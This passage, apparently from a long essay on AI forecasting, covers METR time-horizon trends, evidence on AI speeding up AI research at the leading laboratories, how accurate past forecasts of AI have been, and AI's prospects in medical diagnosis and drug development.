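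Few employers would keep a worker who failed half of all assignments, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon is typically about five times the 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, *k* in the formula is 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in 9.5 months, and the 99% horizon would take about three years. The 99% estimate is fragile because it lies so far out on the curve that a handful of badly specified tasks could distort it.

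Repeated attempts help when a computer can check the answer. Seven independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. But a model's attempts are not independent, because it tends to fail the same task for the same reason each time, and outside mathematics and code there is often no easy way to check the answer. OpenAI's agents sometimes submit work that looks finished but that people then have to correct substantially, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

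METR's trend has no direct bearing on physical work, because its tasks involve software. Robots learn more slowly than programs because physical trials take time and failures can break things, and robots also have to be manufactured. Optimists reply that AI able to do research would do robotics research too. That may be right, but the arrival of HLMI would then depend on a second round of progress that no one has measured. This problem doesn't affect forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition excludes physical work.

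### Recursive self-improvement

The trend would also steepen if AI systems sped up AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a more capable successor, which is better at building the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much harder each further advance becomes. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but that the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work because the easy ideas run out. Each doubling then takes 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, though in reality some physical limit would stop the doublings before then. If the next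 doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much work, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and the intervals grow from 12 months to 14.4 and 17.3. Progress then slows down even though AI does more and more of the research.

Computing power limits the loop because an automated researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. Ten thousand copies of a brilliant researcher would have to share the same data centres. Training runs also take weeks or months, and faster programming does not shorten them. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and left the other 45% unchanged, they would finish all of it only twice as fast.

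METR has tried to measure the effect of experiment costs by comparing what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement. It used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible, The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% respectively. Agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets of up to $3,300. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so that threshold has probably changed.

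Researchers often call the remaining limit "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one. This obstacle is temporary if taste improves with scale like other skills, but if it depends on seeing which ideas succeed years later, reinforcement learning will have little feedback to train on.

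### The pace inside the laboratories

The most detailed outside examination of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this estimate, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

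METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

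The doubling depends on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also says the baseline years may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the chart and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Forecasts based on that fit would still extrapolate an acceleration, but a smaller one.

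Outsiders cannot settle such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Mother Jones adds that METR's access depends on the company's goodwill and that one co-author received, and declined, a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR takes no money from the laboratories. The redactions most weaken the finding about bottlenecks, because the public can see the benchmark scores but not the analysis of what might stop the loop, which forecasters need most.

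The other leading companies report less acceleration. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

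Google's leaders have sounded bolder. On 14 October Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said that it was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", as quoted in therandomarchivist's *2027*. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true. If research is getting harder, AI's help may be keeping the index rising at a steady rate. Things may also have changed in six weeks, and executives have reasons to say that their company is beginning recursive self-improvement.

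For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up people's coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. The interviewees agreed much less about what follows, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves, in which case public measurements would lag behind the best systems.

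Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That count is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, because the interviewers invited 182 people, found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason. Four participants brought up time horizons unprompted and described a progression from tasks of one or two hours to projects of more than 40 hours. At METR's latest rate, a 40-hour horizon is two months away, but only on well-specified tasks, which differ from research projects.

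### Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in that year. By August 2026 he gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, which is roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team working without AI. After METR's Anthropic study, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors, including Kokotajlo, now thought this milestone likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

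Their main reason is the 1.7-fold speed-up, which even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance. They extrapolated several measures, including research taste and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would shift the dates based on it together. Kokotajlo accepts the first three premises and expects the feedback loop to overcome any remaining lack of judgment. His November forecast does not depend on the premise about physical work. Zvi accepts most of the same evidence but thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in an accelerating trend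 can move the date a long way.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. The new forecast relies on the second premise, that success on checkable problems carries over to other work. Progress in mathematics is impressive evidence of ability but weak evidence for that premise, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research programme was worth starting.

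Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026. Erdil had argued for slower progress in a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. The argument is that research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so automating the researchers without expanding everything else would not set off an explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mainly about the feedback loop, and about whether an AI that is good at well-defined tasks can do a job.

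The headline dates of 2027 and 2040 make the two forecasts seem further apart than they are, because the dates refer to different events. For AI that outperforms human experts, one forecast gives a 35–65% chance before 2028 and the other about 20% before 2029. That is a large gap, but 20% is still slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die. Much of the remaining difference is the time expected to pass between a machine that can do expert desk work and machines that can do everything else.

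## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

Most people who have made numerical forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 have underestimated them. That record might help in choosing between Erdil's 20% and the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, but it consists mainly of forecasts about test scores, revenue and other things that can be checked within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The only forecasts of human-level AI that anyone can score are old ones that named a date now past.

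### What a score can show

Over several questions, a forecaster's Brier score is the average of the squared penalties, so lower is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers some numbers to try it on. It reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress over 2025, including whether OpenAI's ratings of the dangers from its own models would rise. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the score is

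[(1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²] / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.26.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the survey. But three questions are too few to prove much. If the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had not changed, the survey's score would have been 0.12.

A single question gives even less evidence of a forecaster's skill. A 60% forecast gets a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets the larger penalty four times in ten. One outcome can only shift the odds about which of two forecasters is better. If those odds start even, and one forecaster gave the event 90% while the other gave it 60%, the event happening moves them to 60:40 in favor of the first, because 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A hundred 60% forecasts would be a real test, because if the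 forecaster is calibrated, between 50 and 70 of the events should happen about 95% of the time.

That last calculation assumes that the events are independent, and events in AI usually aren't. If a single cause makes models improve faster than expected, dozens of forecasts go wrong together, and those errors are closer to one mistake than to dozens.

### Who expected too little

In October the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had forecast (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

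The gap was widest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, also a LEAP panel member, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, passing the experts' figure about four years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Only the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

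Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even the scenario *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

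Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd had also misread the benchmark scale. A rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points a year to a low score will end up far too low.

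Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and by Todd's account only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's about AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's about agents joining the workforce that year.

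Both verdicts can be right, since a prediction that comes true slightly late still counts as a miss under a strict deadline. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence. But taking up to three times as long as predicted matters more for longer forecasts. If the same factor applied to them, something predicted to take three years might take nine.

### Two reviews with different results

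Todd chose which forecasts to include and had already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so it helps to compare that account with forecasts collected in advance. Epoch AI's review covers 421 people, most of whom came to the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than ESPAI's respondents.

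| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
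| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and the cybersecurity forecast was the furthest off. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure still gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated one explains about a fifth of the error.

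Forecasters did much worse in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

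These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate.

Much of the difference between the two reviews probably comes from the length of the forecasts. Someone who underestimates the rate of progress makes a small error over one year and a large one over three. The AI Digest's respondents also followed AI closely and knew the latest scores. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it.

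### Time horizons and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's panelists might also have done better with that formula. When their spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this result when it published the forecasts.

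Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, slower than even METR's average of every 6.4 months since 2019. At the rate METR had measured for models since 2023, a doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year. METR's rates describe horizons at 50% success, and those at 80% may grow at a different pace. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought that forecast was on track. The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Starting from the May figure, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the slower average rate since 2019.

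The other case concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In 2025 LEAP asked whether AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Opinions on 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving more than 81% and another quarter less than about 30%. ESPAI's respondents had been more sceptical at the end of 2024, when their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

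On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, after working on it for about six weeks with the company's AI, Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and Claude several surprising and crucial steps, according to Port's commentary for Estonian public radio, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. On 8 September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents produced in 88 hours.

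The proof does not show that 60% by 2040 was a bad forecast, and the penalty for it is only 0.16. The forecasts for earlier dates look much worse, with penalties of 0.81 for the 10% and 0.64 for the 20%. These count as one mistake, because a single proof settles all three dates. But the mistake is more informative than a single outcome usually is, because someone who had given a 50% chance by 2027 would have assigned the outcome five times the probability that the median expert did.

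Some of the low forecasts may have reflected expectations about the Clay Institute's timing rather than AI's ability. LEAP counts a solution only if there are credible reports of it from the institute. If people say that AI substantially assisted them, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Several forecasters pointed to the institute's two-year wait between publication and prize, and concluded that a solution by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. The question doesn't require a prize, however, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president has said only that it has not decided whether to award one. If no credible report comes from the institute by the end of 2027, the question will resolve "no"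 for that date, and the 10% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.81.

Other panelists were wrong about the technology. Several argued that language models could recombine known techniques but not produce the new ideas such a problem needs.

### The receding horizon

Forecasts of human-level AI have a longer history of erring in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. The Dartmouth organisers expected "a significant advance" from ten people working for two months, and Obsolete's book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes the recurring cycle of hype and disappointment that followed. For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which most commonly placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If that wait never shrinks as the years pass, such predictions are no help in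 estimating the date.

The data behind this pattern are limited. They consist of ninety-five predictions made over about six decades by people who had no common definition of human-level AI. People who thought it was centuries away also had little reason to publish a date. Polls include such people, and their results look different. In Michie's 1972 poll, more respondents chose "more than fifty years" than chose twenty years.

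ESPAI allows a more direct test of whether the predicted date keeps receding. The 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so it has moved earlier, whereas a receding date would move about a year later every year. However, 18 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, so a sceptic can argue that researchers have only now arrived at the traditional answer. The sceptic will have a good case if the wait is still 18 years in 2030.

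### From benchmark scores to human-level AI

Forecasters disagree about whether benchmark skills are a large part of what separates today's systems from human-level AI. Unless they are, experts' underestimates of benchmark scores don't imply that human-level AI will come sooner than experts say. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate overall. The people with later dates did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Epoch AI notes in its review that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give a late date for HLMI, and names Erdil as an example. High scores alone give such a person no reason to change the date.

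Suppose a researcher expects machines to master mathematics and software by 2036 and everything else, including plumbing, by 2042. The researcher's date for HLMI is 2042. If machines master mathematics and software in 2028 instead, the date is still 2042 unless this speeds up the rest. If AI researchers double the pace from 2028, the remaining 14 years of work take seven, and HLMI arrives in 2035.

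The inference is therefore about as strong as the case for recursive self-improvement. It is stronger for AGI as LEAP defines it, which excludes physical work, than for HLMI. It is also stronger for old forecasts than for new ones. ESPAI's date of 2042 comes from answers given in December 2024, before most of the surprises. Forecasters who moved to earlier dates in November 2026 have already taken this evidence into account and should not adjust for it again.

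Longer-range forecasts also seem to have been too late, judging by current opinion. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and how quickly that much would become available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges it about twenty years too late, although most of its premises held up. But that judgment compares the forecast with newer ones, not with the actual arrival of human-level AI. A firmer test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question in the 2022 tournament on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%.

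### Social effects and catastrophe

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that radiology would cease to be a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining why he was wrong. The technology arrived later than he expected, and he estimates that about a hundred systems for interpreting scans have federal approval. But cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. If AI cuts the time per scan by a third and the number of scans rises by half, hospitals need the same number of radiologist hours as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to anyone.

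More recent forecasts of AI's social effects have been too low in some cases and too high in others. Even the AI Digest's enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025, and three times as much public concern as there was. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The commentator Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Benchmark progress alone is not enough to predict how firms, hospitals and voters will respond to AI.

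The evidence is even weaker for forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero, meaning the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. But there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so the comparison could have missed a modest link by chance.

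More years of data may not help much in judging forecasts of unlikely catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.5%. If none happens, their squared-error penalties are 0.0025 and 0.000025, and the odds that the second forecaster is right rather than the first rise by a factor of only 0.995/0.95 = 1.05. The two could disagree tenfold about the danger for decades before anyone could clearly tell from the record which of them was right.

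## Cures for disease and longer lives

Optimists about human-level AI often promise that it will cure disease. That promise combines three claims: AI will diagnose patients more accurately, find treatments faster, and reduce deaths. Each can be true without the next, because a correct diagnosis does little for someone with an untreatable illness, and a new drug prevents few deaths if most patients never receive it. AI already diagnoses simulated cases better than generalist doctors, and in the best-documented example it shortened early drug discovery by a year or more. Whether deaths fall sharply depends more on clinical trials and health systems, which have changed much less.

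### Diagnosis in simulated cases

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which uses several AI agents to play different parts in a medical consultation. The system starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases. Generalist physicians, who could consult reference works, correctly diagnosed 36.1% and 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO chose would have cost a third to a half as much as the doctors'.

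The doctors worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the journal's cases at an estimated cost of $8,400 each. Microsoft's system of agents raised accuracy by about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases.

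Microsoft had tested an earlier version, which King and Nori (2025) described in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. They reported up to 85% accuracy on the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. In the new study, the system's score is nearly the same but only 2.3 times the doctors' score. The size of the lead evidently depends a good deal on the doctors and the conditions they work under.

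According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the researchers took the emergency cases from hospital records, choosing patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis and leaving out those who went straight to intensive care. A second AI system answered MAI-DxO's questions from the record, and could make up a plausible answer where the record had none. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis used as the answer key in 13 of them, or 18%. If the other records contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them. The true rate may be lower if the clinicians picked doubtful records to review. Such errors lower the doctors' scores too, so they cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on who did better.

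None of this measures what happens to patients. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department, and the system correctly diagnoses 335 more of them than a doctor would at first. If the hospital would have corrected four-fifths of those mistakes within a day or two, and one in ten of the remaining patients would have died from the delay, the system saves about seven lives. Nobody has measured those two fractions, so the result could be much higher or lower. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Hospitals may therefore adopt such systems before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer.

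### One drug from target to patient

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target and its molecule. One program searched papers, patents and data on diseased tissue for proteins that might drive the scarring, and ranked one called TNIK first. Another program then generated molecules to block it.

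Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate ready for safety testing. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. By those figures, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years, though Insilico chose the comparison.

The drug then had to go through trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a small group; phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works; and phase 3 checks this in a larger group. After a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers, the schedule was as follows:

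| Stage | Dates | Length | Treatment per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2a, 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months | 12 weeks |
| Interval before phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | None |
| Phase 3, about 320 patients | September 2026 to October 2029 (estimated) | 37 months | 52 weeks |

The phase 2a dates come from *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico's staff, and the phase 3 dates from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The three rows together cover more than six years, but the treatment periods for one patient in each trial would add up to only 64 weeks, or about 15 months. The rest of the time goes to finding patients, following them up, analysing results and preparing the next trial.

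Recruitment accounts for much of the length of phase 3. In phase 2a, 22 hospitals needed nine months to enrol 71 patients. At the same rate per hospital, the 47 hospitals in phase 3 would need 19 months to enrol 320, and the last patient would finish treatment a year later. Recruitment and treatment would therefore take up 31 of the 37 months. AI could help hospitals find eligible patients, and better organisation might shorten the two-year interval between the trials, but neither would shorten the year of treatment.

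The phase 2a result was encouraging but weak. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 mL, and combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 mL, so chance could explain it. The measurement is also noisy. Two patients had readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL. Data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC.

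Even after a successful phase 3 trial, a drug would still need to be reviewed by the regulator, manufactured and delivered. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. Pills are relatively easy to make in bulk, but antibody drugs, such as an AI-optimised asthma treatment now in two phase 3 trials, must be produced in living cells and injected.

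### What a tenfold gain in discovery would do

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test, approve and bring to patients. That is 12 years in all, within the limit of 15 that Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives for drug development. If discovery becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the total is

4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years.

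A tenfold gain in discovery therefore makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast, and even instant discovery would leave eight years.

The effect on medicine as a whole could be much larger. If researchers make 50 years' worth of discoveries in five, and each drug still needs eight more years to reach patients, the last one arrives in year 13 instead of year 58. But that schedule requires hospitals to test ten times as many drugs at once. Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, so ten times as many trials at today's prices would cost about $1.4 trillion a year. Without that expansion, many drugs would have to wait for testing, and the main benefit would be a wider choice of drugs to test.

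The need to wait for earlier trials also limits progress. If a second drug depends on trial results from the first, and a third on results from the second, three rounds take 25 years even with fast discovery, compared with 36 today.

Choosing better drug candidates could matter more than finding them faster. About 12% of candidates win approval, a rate that has changed little in decades. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. (These rates multiply to about 6%, half of KSL's 12%, presumably because the two sources cover different sets of drugs.) If every drug passed phase 1, approvals would rise by at most 43%. Doubling the pass rate in phase 2, where most drugs turn out not to work, would double approvals. Bilodeau reports that the few AI-discovered drugs to reach trials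 have done better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last into later phases.

### Amodei's argument for a compressed century

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case for much faster progress. It predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei describes this AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

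Amodei thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Biologists, for example, knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. Many discoveries are also independent of each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold.

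The estimate also requires the rest of medicine to speed up along with the major discoveries. If those discoveries supply half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its present rate, total progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Ten years then bring 55 years of progress, and five bring about 27. Amodei assumes a larger speedup because he thinks almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

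For clinical trials, he argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support this. For a standard trial that compares the average outcomes of two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is about

*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²,

where *δ* is the drug's average effect and *σ* is how much outcomes vary between patients. If the effect is a fifth of the variation, each group needs 400 patients. If the two are equal, it needs 16. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast.

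### Objections from the laboratory and from trials

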